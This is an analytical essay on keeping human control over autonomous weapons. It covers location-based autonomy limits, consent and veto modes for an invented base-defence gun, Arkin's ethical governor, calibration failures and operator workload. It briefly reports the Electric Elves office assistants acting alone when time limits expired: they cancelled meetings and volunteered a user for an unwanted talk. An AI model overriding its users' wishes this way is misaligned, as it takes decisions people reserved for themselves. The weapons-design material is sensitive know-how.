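Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, would base a weapon's autonomy on location. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he argues that human approval of each engagement requires a radio link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He would have a commander make the decision earlier, while there is still time for a human to do so.

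Under his scheme, each weapon carries a certified rating for each task it may perform. Commanders divide the operating area into cells, classify the risk in each and set a temporary limit on autonomy there. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated weapon could engage a defined class of target by itself. In a cell containing a hospital, only a more highly rated weapon could do so, and any other would need direct human control. When the limit expires or the weapon crosses a boundary, it drops to its most restrictive mode until it has a new designation.

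Carey notes that commanders already choose programs for Aegis. He thinks this won't work for large numbers of attack drones, because one drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in a single flight. A program cautious enough for the village would lose most of the benefit of autonomy elsewhere, and jamming may prevent anyone from changing the program during the flight. A map and a clock loaded before launch could select the program without a radio link.

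Weapons limited by place and time are not new. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo at submarines. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. He contrasts it with LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. In both cases, the quality of the weapon mattered less than how sure people could be about what else was in the area.

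That certainty is hard to keep. The village of Daeseong-dong lies inside the southern half of the DMZ, and North Korean soldiers have crossed the zone on foot to defect. Yet Velez-Green defends the SGR-A1 partly on the ground that the DMZ contains no civilians, and reports that Samsung programmed the gun to identify any person there as an enemy, which in effect makes the whole zone one cell with a permanent classification. An expiry time forces someone to review the classification, but it cannot protect a family that walks into an "empty" cell ten minutes after a commander has signed for it.

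Navigation is another weak point. Without satellite positioning, a drone's estimate of its position gradually becomes less accurate, and Carey would refuse to certify it for autonomous operation in any cell too small for its likely error. The base-defence gun avoids this problem because it does not move, but its rules must specify whether the mode depends on the cell under the gun, the cell under the target or the cell where wreckage and stray rounds will land. If the target is a drone flying at 40 m/s, it crosses a 200-metre cell in five seconds, so the mode could change several times during one engagement. The safest rule is to apply the strictest mode assigned to any cell that the target may enter before the rounds reach it or where anything may fall.

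Carey's case against human approval is also weaker for this gun than for a drone deep in enemy territory. He accepts that approval of individual attacks can work when the link holds and there is time to deliberate. A cable can connect the gun to its operator, who often has most of a minute to decide. A map can therefore help the operator, but it is a poor reason to remove the operator.

### Settings for the base-defence gun

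These methods can work together if the strictest result always applies. The table below applies this rule to the invented gun. It assumes the commander has checked that no civilian or friendly flights are due for the next two hours.

| Target | Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone over empty ground | Veto for those two hours, consent at other times | A camera has ruled out a crewed aircraft, and wreckage would fall where there is nobody to hurt |
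| The same drone near a clinic | Consent | Stray rounds or wreckage could hit patients, while letting the drone through could also kill people, so someone has to weigh the two |
| Crewed aircraft | Consent, from the base commander | A mistake kills everyone aboard, and the aircraft may simply be lost |
| Person on foot | Consent, with no setting that can loosen it | The person may be a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender |

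Some buyers would keep the first row in consent mode permanently, since a lone drone that the radar detects at 3,000 m leaves time for a person to answer. Veto mode is worth its risk mainly when several drones arrive together or when the ridge hides them until late. The mode also depends on which row of the table the software picks. If fog blinds the camera, the gun should treat every drone-sized track as a crewed aircraft, even though that makes a real drone harder to stop.

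### Who may loosen the setting

On an Aegis ship, only the captain may activate doctrine, though the captain can delegate this by written order to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's combat centre during a watch. Galluch had 18 years of experience when he took command of a destroyer. *Army of None* compares this with the first time a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a friendly aircraft in 2003, when a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training made the decision. Patriot crews then had a handful of modes, with rules that engineers had written years before. Aegis crews write their own rules, so they are more likely to understand what they have activated.

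Tightening the limits on when the gun can fire should require less authority than loosening them. A junior operator who sees a light aircraft on a camera should be able to put the gun into consent mode at once, without finding the commander. If the operator is wrong, the gun requests authorisation unnecessarily, whereas wrongly loosening the setting may let it kill someone without authorisation.

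Letting the operator tighten the setting but not loosen it creates two risks. A nervous operator could tighten it during a mass attack, and drones would get through while the crew looked for someone senior enough to loosen it. An enemy who could send a false command to tighten it could easily slow the gun down. The base could reduce both risks by accepting that command only from the operator's own console and by having an officer on every watch with authority to loosen the setting. The remaining risk is probably worth accepting on a base with civilian aircraft nearby.

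Software may tighten a setting on its own, for example when a camera fails. It should loosen one only in ways a person has authorised in advance, such as when a drone enters a map cell that a commander has opened. Under such a scheme, the officer who draws the map is loosening control over the weapon and needs the authority to do so, even if the task looks clerical. A technician who installs software that changes what counts as a drone needs the same authority.

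Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, suggests a method for making these advance decisions properly, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would prepare an "advance control directive" by working with the weapon in training and simulation, slowing fast engagements down to examine each choice. The directive would then authorise particular actions under particular conditions. Aegis doctrine is the closest thing to a working example. The medical comparison is limited because commanders, unlike patients, decide what happens to other people. Devitt does not specify the legal rules or limits that the directive should contain.

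### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when operators misjudge which mode a machine is in. If a gun has both consent and veto modes, either mistake can be fatal. An operator who thinks the gun is in consent mode may take a few more seconds to examine an aircraft they are unsure about, and the gun may fire on it because it is actually in veto mode. An operator who thinks the gun is in veto mode may leave it to deal with a drone, when it is actually in consent mode and will not fire without approval.

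Operators can lose track of what a machine will do when its mode changes, even if the software works as designed. This happened in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which Elish used to show how blame falls on operators. When the autopilot disconnected, the flight-control software moved from "normal law", which prevents pilots from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which relaxes that protection. The pilots correctly identified the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds, but did not realise that they had caused a stall until it was too late to recover. *Army of None* attributes the crash to the pilots and the automation together, and it is hard to isolate how much the change of mode contributed.

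The more finely a gun's settings distinguish between targets, the harder they are to keep in mind. A single switch has only one position to remember, but a map with expiring cells and separate rules for drones and aircraft may put two objects on the same screen in different modes, and one object's mode may change while the operator is looking at the other. The operator needs to know the gun's permission state, which is the set of actions its software will carry out at that moment without fresh human input. The red or green light on an Aegis key shows the crew whether the weapons can fire, but not which targets the computer will choose.

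The base-defence gun should therefore show the mode beside each target, in words such as "WILL FIRE IN 12 s" or "WAITING FOR YOU", along with the time any special permission expires. A change to a looser mode should not take effect while the operator is considering a request for that target. Separate buttons for "fire" and "do not fire" should work the same way in every mode, so that an operator who has decided doesn't have to remember whether the gun will fire if they do nothing.

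The log should record who set each mode, on what authority and until when, and any change that the gun rejected. Carey wants every boundary on his map to have an author, a rating, a timestamp and an expiry, so that investigators can ask whether a commander classified the cell correctly. Investigators also need a record of what the screen displayed. If the gun was in veto mode while the screen read "WAITING FOR YOU", the log should show this so that nobody can blame the operator for waiting.

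## When the machine should ask

A gun in consent mode sends a request before every shot. If its commanders allow it to fire at some targets without approval, it needs triggers, which are conditions that make the software hold fire and send a request. If these conditions are too narrow, the gun will shoot at things a person would have spared. Conditions that are too broad will send the operator more requests than they can handle and use up time the base doesn't have.

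### What can trigger a request

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as Canning's rule that an operator must decide whenever the target is a person. The rule applies regardless of the software's confidence level, and an inspector can check whether the gun follows it. But the software has to recognise a person before it can apply the rule.

Low confidence is a more flexible trigger. Recognition software usually gives each label a confidence score, such as "drone, 0.95", and designers can make the gun send a request whenever the score falls below a threshold.

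The machine can also ask when its sensors disagree. For example, the radar track might fit a small drone while the camera shows a wing ten metres across. Each sensor's software may be confident, so comparing the two can reveal a mistake that neither confidence figure would. Oktenli's Modern War Institute essay proposes a similar check within the machine, for example if the gun prepared to fire at an object its own software had labelled a light aircraft.

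The last reason to ask is a situation outside the limits a commander approved, such as a drone flying beyond the 2,000 m line. Directive 3000.09 then requires the gun to break off the engagement or ask its operator.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reviewed earlier methods for civilian software. Some handed a decision to a person when a mistake could do serious harm or when the software lacked the ability to decide. Another compared the expected benefit of handing over the decision with that of acting alone, and one handed over only when the software was uncertain. An armed robot using only the uncertainty test could shoot a person without asking if its software classified the target with high confidence.

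It is safer for the machine to send a request when any one of the triggers occurs, and to display the reason. An operator who reads "camera and radar disagree" instead of just "Approve target?" knows what to look at.

### Arkin's governor and advisor

Ronald Arkin, who argued that robots might one day commit fewer wrongful killings than soldiers do, designed software to apply rules of this kind just before a shot. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, described it to the US Army Research Office, which supported the work, as an artificial "conscience". Its central part is the ethical governor, which sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. For each proposed attack, the governor goes through these steps:

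1. It turns sensor data into statements such as "the target is inside the approved area" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It looks for prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may shoot). A single prohibition that applies blocks the attack.
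4. It looks for an obligation, meaning a rule for this mission that requires an attack on this kind of target. Without one it blocks the attack, even if nothing forbids it.
5. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that does the least harm to civilians and buildings, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for the target's importance.
6. If the attack has passed every step, it sets a variable called "permission to fire" to true.

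Several of these steps resemble the triggers above, but they don't produce requests. If an attack fails any step, the governor blocks it and reports why. The robot fires without further human input once an attack passes them all.

A human gives approval before the mission, through a second program called the responsibility advisor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes its five steps. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and a server checks whether they have authority. They then choose a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. The program presents the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each obligation. It next shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally,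 the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

Arkin and colleagues offer this as a reply to Sparrow, who argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for such a robot's mistakes. The typed name establishes who accepted responsibility. But the operator typed it before take-off, knowing the rules and the kinds of target but not which people the robot would find.

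During the mission, people can overrule the governor to stop a shot or to force one. One operator can stop a permitted shot at once from the console. Forcing a shot the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The screen lists the rules the shot would break, the operator ticks each one, and the software notifies higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wise to omit the option to force a shot, so that the system can err only by not firing.

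The override logic uses a single signal to reverse whatever the governor has decided, so an operator trying to stop a shot could permit it instead. This would happen if the governor had permitted the shot but switched to "do not fire" just before the operator sent the signal. Taken literally, the logic would reverse the new decision. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software applied it to the outcome of the override rather than to pressing the button. Separate commands for "fire" and "do not fire" would avoid the problem.

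Arkin's group built prototypes of both programs in MissionLab, its software for planning and simulating robot missions. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the site was a protected cultural landmark. In another, the governor chose a bomb release point that spared a hospital and an apartment building beside an enemy convoy but might have killed people in a nearby taxi. The weapon data were hypothetical, and both simulations assumed that the drone had identified its targets correctly, which may be the hardest part of the job.

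The advisor was only partly complete. An experimenter tested it by playing an inexperienced user and checking that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared. Arkin and colleagues said experiments were still under way to find out whether reading them makes operators obey the law more often. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes a 2007 design report in which Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

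### Asking, waiting and asking again

In Arkin's system, the operator can intervene but never receives a request. An armed robot that does send requests needs a plan for what to do in the seconds while it waits for a reply, because the operator may be busy or the link may fail. Scerri and colleagues worked on this problem after some embarrassing failures with office software.

Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant called Friday. It could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. At first it learned from its user's past choices both what to do and when to ask. When it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues sat in a meeting room waiting for someone who might not be coming. The researchers therefore added a time limit of five minutes, after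 which the assistant acted by itself. Once it was running around the clock, the new version produced four memorable failures:

- One assistant wrongly cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One of the assistants delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
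- The assistant that had cancelled the meeting with the division director also volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give, again when the time limit ran out.

The time limit ended the waiting by forcing the assistant to make decisions it had already classified as ones it should not make alone. The 50 delays to the meeting had a different cause. Each was reasonable on its own, but the software did not take their total into account.

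Scerri and colleagues replaced the single request with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps. They write H for handing the decision to the human, A for letting the software decide, and D for an action that gives the human more time but has a drawback, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. H(5)A, the strategy that had failed, means "ask, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone". HDHA means "ask, postpone the meeting, ask again, then decide alone".

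To compare strategies, the software considers each moment when an answer could arrive. It takes the quality of the decision that whoever is in control would make, subtracts the harm done by waiting until then, and multiplies the result by the probability that the answer arrives at that moment. It adds up these products for each strategy and picks the strategy with the highest total. No strategy is best in every situation. Extending the time available helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time makes no difference if the person is about to answer or never will.

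By the same reasoning, the software should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's judgment over its own. If the loss per minute does not grow and the chance of a reply stays constant, the software should wait indefinitely. In an office it usually has to take the decision back at some point, because the loss per minute rises once people are sitting in the room.

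Users could also set fixed rules, such as forbidding the assistant to act alone five minutes before a meeting. The assistant then chose the best strategy that obeyed those rules. Over seven months in 2000, the assistants handled nearly 700 meetings. Most users had roughly half their meetings rescheduled, and the software usually made at least half of those changes by itself. Scerri and colleagues judged its decisions sensible, but they were among its ten or so users, and a bad decision wasted only half an hour of their time.

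Some of this applies to the base-defence gun. The gun cannot postpone a drone, but it can take reversible steps while the operator thinks. It can broadcast a radio warning, which might make a lost pilot turn away, and sound an alarm so that people take shelter, which reduces the harm if the drone gets through. If the operator has not answered after 20 seconds, the gun can send the request to a second person. An "A" at the end of the strategy is much harder to apply here, since it would mean firing because nobody replied.

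*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applied the method to many drones and a few people, but presented only initial results. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2009) later criticised such methods for dividing time into steps, which made the handovers inaccurate. A ten-second step would do no harm in planning a meeting, but it would use up all the operator's time if the ridge hid the drone until it was 1,000 m away.

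### When asking beats acting alone

The office model assumed that a user who answered was right, but a weapon operator may be wrong. A simpler calculation for a single request can account for this.

Suppose the target is hostile with probability p = 0.95, and the penalty is 100 points for a wrongful shot and 20 for a missed attacker. All numbers in this example are invented. For simplicity, assume that a shot fired without delay always hits.

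If the gun fires without asking, it loses 100 points whenever the target is not hostile:

(1 − 0.95) × 100 = 5

If it holds fire, it loses 20 points whenever the target is hostile:

0.95 × 20 = 19

Asking can go wrong in three ways. The operator may approve a wrongful request, reject a rightful one, or approve a rightful one too late. Let these happen 20%, 5% and 5% of the time. The gun then stops an attacker only if the operator approves and the delay doesn't spoil the shot, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The other 9.75% of attackers get through. The expected loss from asking is therefore:

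(0.05 × 0.20 × 100) + (0.95 × 0.0975 × 20) = 1.00 + 1.85 = 2.85

Asking before firing results in a little over half the loss of firing without asking. This advantage disappears if the operator is careless or slow (last two rows of the table).

| What the gun does | Loss from wrongful shots | Loss from missed attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires without asking | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Holds fire | 0 | 19.00 | 19.00 |
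| Asks | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.85 |
| Asks, but the operator approves 80% of wrongful requests | 4.00 | 1.85 | 5.85 |
| Asks, but delay loses 30% of attackers | 1.00 | 6.37 | 7.37 |

Let w be the share of wrongful requests that the operator approves. The expected loss is 5w + 1.85 if the gun asks and 5 if it fires alone. The two are equal when w = 3.15 ÷ 5 = 0.63, so if the operator approves more than about 63% of wrongful requests, the gun does better on these figures without an operator. If the operator approves only 20% of them, asking stops being the better choice when delay loses about 17% of attackers. Experiments are needed to measure how often real operators approve wrongful requests, and the delay depends on the link, the screen and how many other requests are waiting.

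The calculation also gives a threshold for the confidence trigger. With the careful, prompt operator, asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.53 and 0.98. Below that range, the gun should hold fire without asking, because the target is probably harmless and the operator might approve the shot by mistake. Above it, firing without asking has the lowest expected loss, because the operator would prevent too few wrongful shots to make up for the attackers missed through delay and mistaken refusals.

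### What the calculation leaves out

The law of war does not let an armed force trade its duties against expected losses in this way. If an operator is free and there is time to ask, the force must still verify a target that is 99% likely to be hostile. Designers can treat legal duties as Scerri's users treated their fixed rules, by first removing every option the law forbids and then choosing the remaining option with the lowest expected loss.

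The penalties are also a choice, and they can change whether the gun should ask. If a wrongful shot carried a penalty of only 20 points, the same as a missed attacker, the expected penalty would be 1 for firing alone and about 2.05 for asking, so the gun would never ask about this target. At 1,000 points for a wrongful shot, the expected penalty would be 50 for firing alone, 19 for holding and about 11.85 for asking. With the careless operator, asking would rise to about 41.85, and holding would be the best choice. A poor operator can therefore be a reason to hold fire rather than to let the gun act alone. Whoever sets the two penalties decides how much risk to civilians the base will accept, so a commander should sign for them rather than leave them to a programmer.

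The easiest number to get wrong is p, because it can be much lower than the accuracy a manufacturer advertises. In the earlier example, software that labelled 99% of objects correctly mistook five of a year's 500 light aircraft for drones. If 20 hostile drones also come within range that year and the software labels them all correctly, only 20 of the 25 objects labelled "drone" are drones, so p is 0.80.

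At that figure, the loss is 20 for firing without asking, 16 for holding and about 5.6 for asking. A designer who put 0.99 into the formula would conclude that the gun should fire without asking, which is the worst of the three choices. The mistake is most serious on quiet days, when nearly everything in the sky is harmless. During a mass attack, most small objects are drones, so the same label is more likely to be correct.

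### When the machine is wrong and confident

The software can also report high confidence in a wrong answer, and then it makes no request. Suppose engineers trained the gun's software on drones, birds and light aircraft, and an ultralight (a very small crewed aircraft) approaches head-on through haze. The software has no label for ultralights, so it must assign one of its three labels, and it returns "drone, 0.99".

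None of the triggers activates. The figure is above the threshold, the camera shows a small blur consistent with the radar, and the object is inside the approved area. The fixed rule for crewed aircraft doesn't apply because the software has not labelled the object as one. The gun fires, and the operator never gets to decide. Arkin's governor could fail in the same way, because most of its checks rely on sensor data.

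Engineers call software calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 objects it labels "drone, 0.95", about 950 should be drones. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern image-recognition networks tended to be overconfident, and that a simple adjustment, fitted on examples kept aside from training, largely corrected this. But the adjustment relies on new objects resembling those examples. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several methods and found that their confidence figures became less reliable as the data differed more from the training data. Good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to unfamiliar data.

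Neither study involved weapons, and methods have improved since, but the difficulty remains. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies of people working with AI, still lists trouble with inputs unlike the training data among the limits of AI agents. It recommends that agents defer complex or ambiguous decisions to human experts. This is good advice when the software can detect the ambiguity, but its score of 0.99 for the ultralight gives no sign of any.

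Suppose the software reports a 0.99 probability that each object in a group is hostile, but only 90% of them are. With the earlier figures, the formula gives an expected loss of 1 for firing without asking and about 2.1 for asking, so the gun fires. The true expected losses are 10 and about 3.8, so it should have asked.

A detector for unfamiliar inputs can also trigger a request. It measures how much an object's sensor data differ from the training examples and sends a request if the difference is large, even when the label has high confidence. The limit is hard to set, because a strict one sends the operator a request for every odd reflection, while a loose one misses the ultralight, whose blurred image may resemble hundreds of drones in the training set. Engineers can test the detector only on unfamiliar objects they have thought of, and an enemy will look for others.

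Evidence that doesn't pass through the recognition software is more useful here. A flight plan, a radio call or a signal from the aircraft's transponder (a device that identifies it to radar) can contradict a label the software assigned with high confidence. Any of these is a reason for the machine to ask, but their absence proves little. Some ultralights, for example, carry no transponder.

The gun could also send the operator a random sample of the cases it would otherwise handle alone, but this would find errors slowly. If one confident label in 200 is wrong and the gun refers one case in ten, the operator sees one of these errors about once in 2,000 cases, and may not recognise it. Engineers would find errors faster by running the software on ordinary air traffic with the gun disconnected, because they can check every label against flight records.

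For the invented gun, a fixed rule gives better protection than a finely tuned threshold if it treats every drone-sized track as a crewed aircraft whenever the camera's view is unclear. In haze, the gun would then request authorisation before firing on the ultralight, however high the label's confidence score. It would also send requests for real drones that the software had labelled correctly, so on a hazy day with many drones in the air, the operator could face more requests than one person can answer.

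## How much time the operator has, and how many requests one person can answer

Haze can multiply requests, but even a single request has to fit into the time budget. In the base-defence example, the target covers 2,400 m at 40 m/s, so the budget is 60 seconds. Suppose the software takes 8 seconds to form a track and classify it, and the radio link takes 4 seconds to carry the request out and the answer back. The operator is left with:

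60 s − 8 s − 4 s = 48 s

Suppose also that the operator needs 10 seconds to reorient (to turn away from whatever they were doing and work out what the screen shows) and then 20 seconds to judge the target. One request takes 30 seconds, so the operator can answer it in time. If a second drone appears at the same moment, the operator finishes with it after 60 seconds, which is 12 seconds too late. An operator who didn't need to reorient for the second drone would still take 50 seconds and finish 2 seconds late. In that case, using a cable instead of the radio would leave enough time for the shot, because it would remove nearly all of the link's 4-second delay.

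| Target | Time budget | Left for the operator | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m/s, detected at 3,000 m | 60 s | 48 s | One |
| 40 m/s, hidden by the ridge until 1,000 m | 10 s | None | None |
| 120 m/s, detected at 3,000 m | 20 s | 8 s | None |
| 120 m/s, detected at 6,000 m | 45 s | 33 s | One |

At 120 m/s the operator has 8 seconds, less than it takes to reorient, so consent mode is impossible unless the radar detects the target from further away. The limit for this gun is a target speed of about 57 m/s (205 km/h), at which the target takes 42 seconds to cover the 2,400 m. Behind the ridge, the software and the link alone take longer than the time available, so the operator's skill makes no difference.

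### When requests arrive at random

Drones rarely arrive at regular intervals. Suppose requests come at random, on average one a minute, and the operator takes 30 seconds on average to handle each. The operator is then busy only half the time, but a request that arrives while the operator is handling another has to wait, and the wait uses up part of its 48 seconds.

Queueing theory gives the result for the simplest case, a single-server queue. It assumes that requests arrive independently of one another, that one operator takes them in order of arrival and never abandons one, and that handling times vary exponentially, so that most are short and a few are very long. The average time from request to answer, including the wait, is then:

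1 ÷ (1/30 − 1/60) = 60 s

These times also vary exponentially, so the share of answers that take longer than 48 seconds is:

e^(−48/60) ≈ 0.45

About 45% of the answers come too late. Even if no request had to wait behind another, 20% would be late, because some decisions take more than 48 seconds on their own.

The exponential assumption is somewhat pessimistic, since it includes decisions that take two minutes. If every request took exactly 30 seconds, about 33% of answers would be late. But the assumption of random arrivals is probably too optimistic. An attacker who wants to overwhelm the base will send drones together, so ten requests could arrive in the same minute even if the average is one a minute.

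### Fan-out

Robot designers usually ask how many robots one person can run, rather than how many requests one person can answer. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gives the standard formula for this number, which it calls "fan-out". The formula uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user stops paying attention to it. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly how long the user must then spend on it to get it working properly again.

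Fan-out = (NT + IE) ÷ IE

Their example is a robot that travels in whatever compass direction the user gives it and stops at the first tree or rock. If it typically runs for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can keep (90 + 30) ÷ 30 = 4 such robots moving.

Olsen and Goodrich acknowledged limits to the formula. Interaction effort grows as the user takes on more robots, because there is more to remember about each one. This effort is also hard to measure, since most of it is mental. A designer can also increase neglect time by making the robot slower.

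Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine in need of help spends waiting (WT):

Fan-out = NT ÷ (IE + WT) + 1

If each robot in the illustration waits an average of 30 seconds for its user, fan-out drops from 4 to 90 ÷ 60 + 1 = 2.5. A robot may wait because the user is busy with another one or has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person will actually manage.

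For armed robots that limit can be far too high. If each gun sends a request every four minutes and needs 30 seconds of the operator's time, the original formula gives a fan-out of 8, but eight guns would keep the operator busy every second of the watch. Four guns already produce one request a minute, the rate at which 45% of answers are late. Because a request to fire expires, the formula is better suited to reconnaissance drones, which can usually circle for an extra minute while they wait for instructions.

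Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That threshold is a reasonable warning sign for general supervision, but it does not predict whether an operator will meet deadlines. The operator in the queue example is busy 50% of the time and still answers almost half the requests late.

### What experiments have measured

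Cummings and Mitchell tested their version on 12 people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers. Each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences, in two half-hour sessions with 7 or 13 unexpected changes of plan. Each participant had one of four levels of computer help. At the lowest level, the screen showed a table of times and targets, and at the highest, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

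Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, happened because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Queueing caused far less. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in the formula, the estimated number of drones one person could handle dropped by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The drop was 36% for the veto group, which had the most automation. The worst result came from the group whose computer highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Those participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

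The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only three people at each level. But the finding about unnoticed problems matters for a gun that asks before firing, because a loud alarm with each request can remove much of the delay in noticing it. The operator still needs time to understand the situation, which Cummings and Mitchell could not measure because a log of cursor movements doesn't show when someone has understood. The 10 seconds for reorientation in the example are therefore a guess, and a buyer should have this time measured on the real screen.

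In a simulation experiment, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tactical Tomahawks, cruise missiles that operators can redirect in flight. They sent the missiles to urgent new targets as these appeared. Their performance and their grasp of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles.

In the same simulation, a simulated superior asked questions through a chat window. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reported that many participants kept answering chat messages while an urgent retargeting task waited, although their instructions repeatedly ranked chat as the least important job. Those who were still typing ten seconds after the alert tended to score lower overall. The correlation was moderate (about −0.29), and Cummings had not planned the analysis. Still, it suggests that the person who answers the gun's requests at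 a base should not also have to keep a radio log.

Such studies are hard to compare. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, collected the highest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in each of several simulations, which ranged from 1 to 12. People managed four or five drones in consent mode, and between 8 and 12 in studies that the review links to veto mode.

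The review's table doesn't quite support the conclusion that dropping the requirement for approval doubles what one operator can do. It lists the Tomahawk study, which had the highest number, as consent mode for mission decisions, with all the flying automated. Operators may have gained most from no longer having to navigate. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues that the review includes, consent mode gave better performance than veto mode with up to four drones. The reviewers assigned the levels of automation after the studies were done, and most of the studies relied on experts to judge whether performance was acceptable. None of these counts measures how many lethal decisions an operator can make carefully in an hour.

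### Drivers taking over from automation

There is far more data on drivers whose automated car asks them to take the wheel. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found average takeover times from under 1 second to almost 20, with most at a few seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they had been looking at a handheld phone. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was urgent, and some took more than 20 seconds. The spread matters more to a weapon's designer than the average, because slow answers can miss the deadline.

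The short times are also a poor guide to the 20 seconds of judgment, though they give some idea of how long people need to turn their attention to a screen. The clock in these studies generally stops when the driver brakes, steers or takes the controls, whether or not the driver has understood the scene. A driver also sees a familiar kind of road and can start with a cautious action, such as slowing down, then correct it a moment later. The gun's operator cannot take back a shot, and must first decide whether a blur on a camera is a drone or a light aircraft, perhaps by comparing it with a radar track and a flight plan.

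### Recent military trials

Military trials have used many more than four drones, though they mostly demonstrate the software. In the final field exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, one commander directed a mixed swarm of air and ground robots at an Army urban training site. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) estimated the commander's workload during these missions. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander was able to complete the missions by giving orders to groups, without having to judge each robot's next step.

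The manufacturer Swarm Aero (2026) reports that in a 2026 US Navy exercise off Key West, a single operator used its software to command seven kinds of air and sea platform through every step from finding a target to assessing the damage. The company also reports that all three live shots hit, but three shots are too few to show much about accuracy. The announcement includes no figures for the operator's workload, decision times or mistakes.

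British work has been more modest. Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, announced in September 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones, aimed at tasks such as reconnaissance. Mediafax's *Noul război* reported that British, American and Australian troops on Salisbury Plain had launched up to six drones at once in June to scan assigned areas and send back images. Receiving images from six drones is a different job from approving six attacks. A buyer should therefore ask a manufacturer how many requests the operator answered, how quickly, and how many answers were right, and treat the number of drones as secondary.

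### How veto mode uses the same seconds

In consent mode, the operator has to answer every request before the deadline or the gun misses its chance to fire. In veto mode, the operator has to answer in time only when a request should be refused. If most drones are obvious at a glance, this frees a lot of time for the doubtful cases. If telling drones from crewed aircraft takes the full 30 seconds, the operator has as much work as before, and a late refusal can kill someone in an aircraft, whereas a late approval in consent mode means a missed shot.

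Suppose the gun reports 60 objects in an hour, of which 57 are drones and 3 are light aircraft that the software has mistaken for drones. The operator would judge every object correctly given enough time, but 45% of the answers come too late. In consent mode, if the gun holds its fire without an answer, about 26 drones get past and the gun fires at none of the aircraft. In veto mode, it fires at all the drones and, on average, between one and two of the aircraft.

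Twenty-six drones can kill more people than one light aircraft carries. But the base may have shelters and a second gun, while the people in the aircraft have no other protection once the gun has wrongly classified it as a target. Commanders should make this comparison with their own numbers before they choose veto mode to relieve an overloaded operator.

The length of the veto period is also a design choice. Cummings and Mitchell's simulation allowed 30 seconds, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that crews of the Patriot air-defence system had about 15 seconds in Iraq. The base-defence gun could wait until the target is almost at 600 m to give the operator the whole 48 seconds, but it would then have no time for a second shot if the first missed. Firing after 15 seconds leaves time for a second shot but gives the operator only half the time needed for a single judgment.

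### Getting more time, or fewer requests

Each remedy changes one of the numbers in the queue calculation. The table starts from the case above, with one operator, one request a minute and an average of 30 seconds to answer each request, and changes one number at a time.

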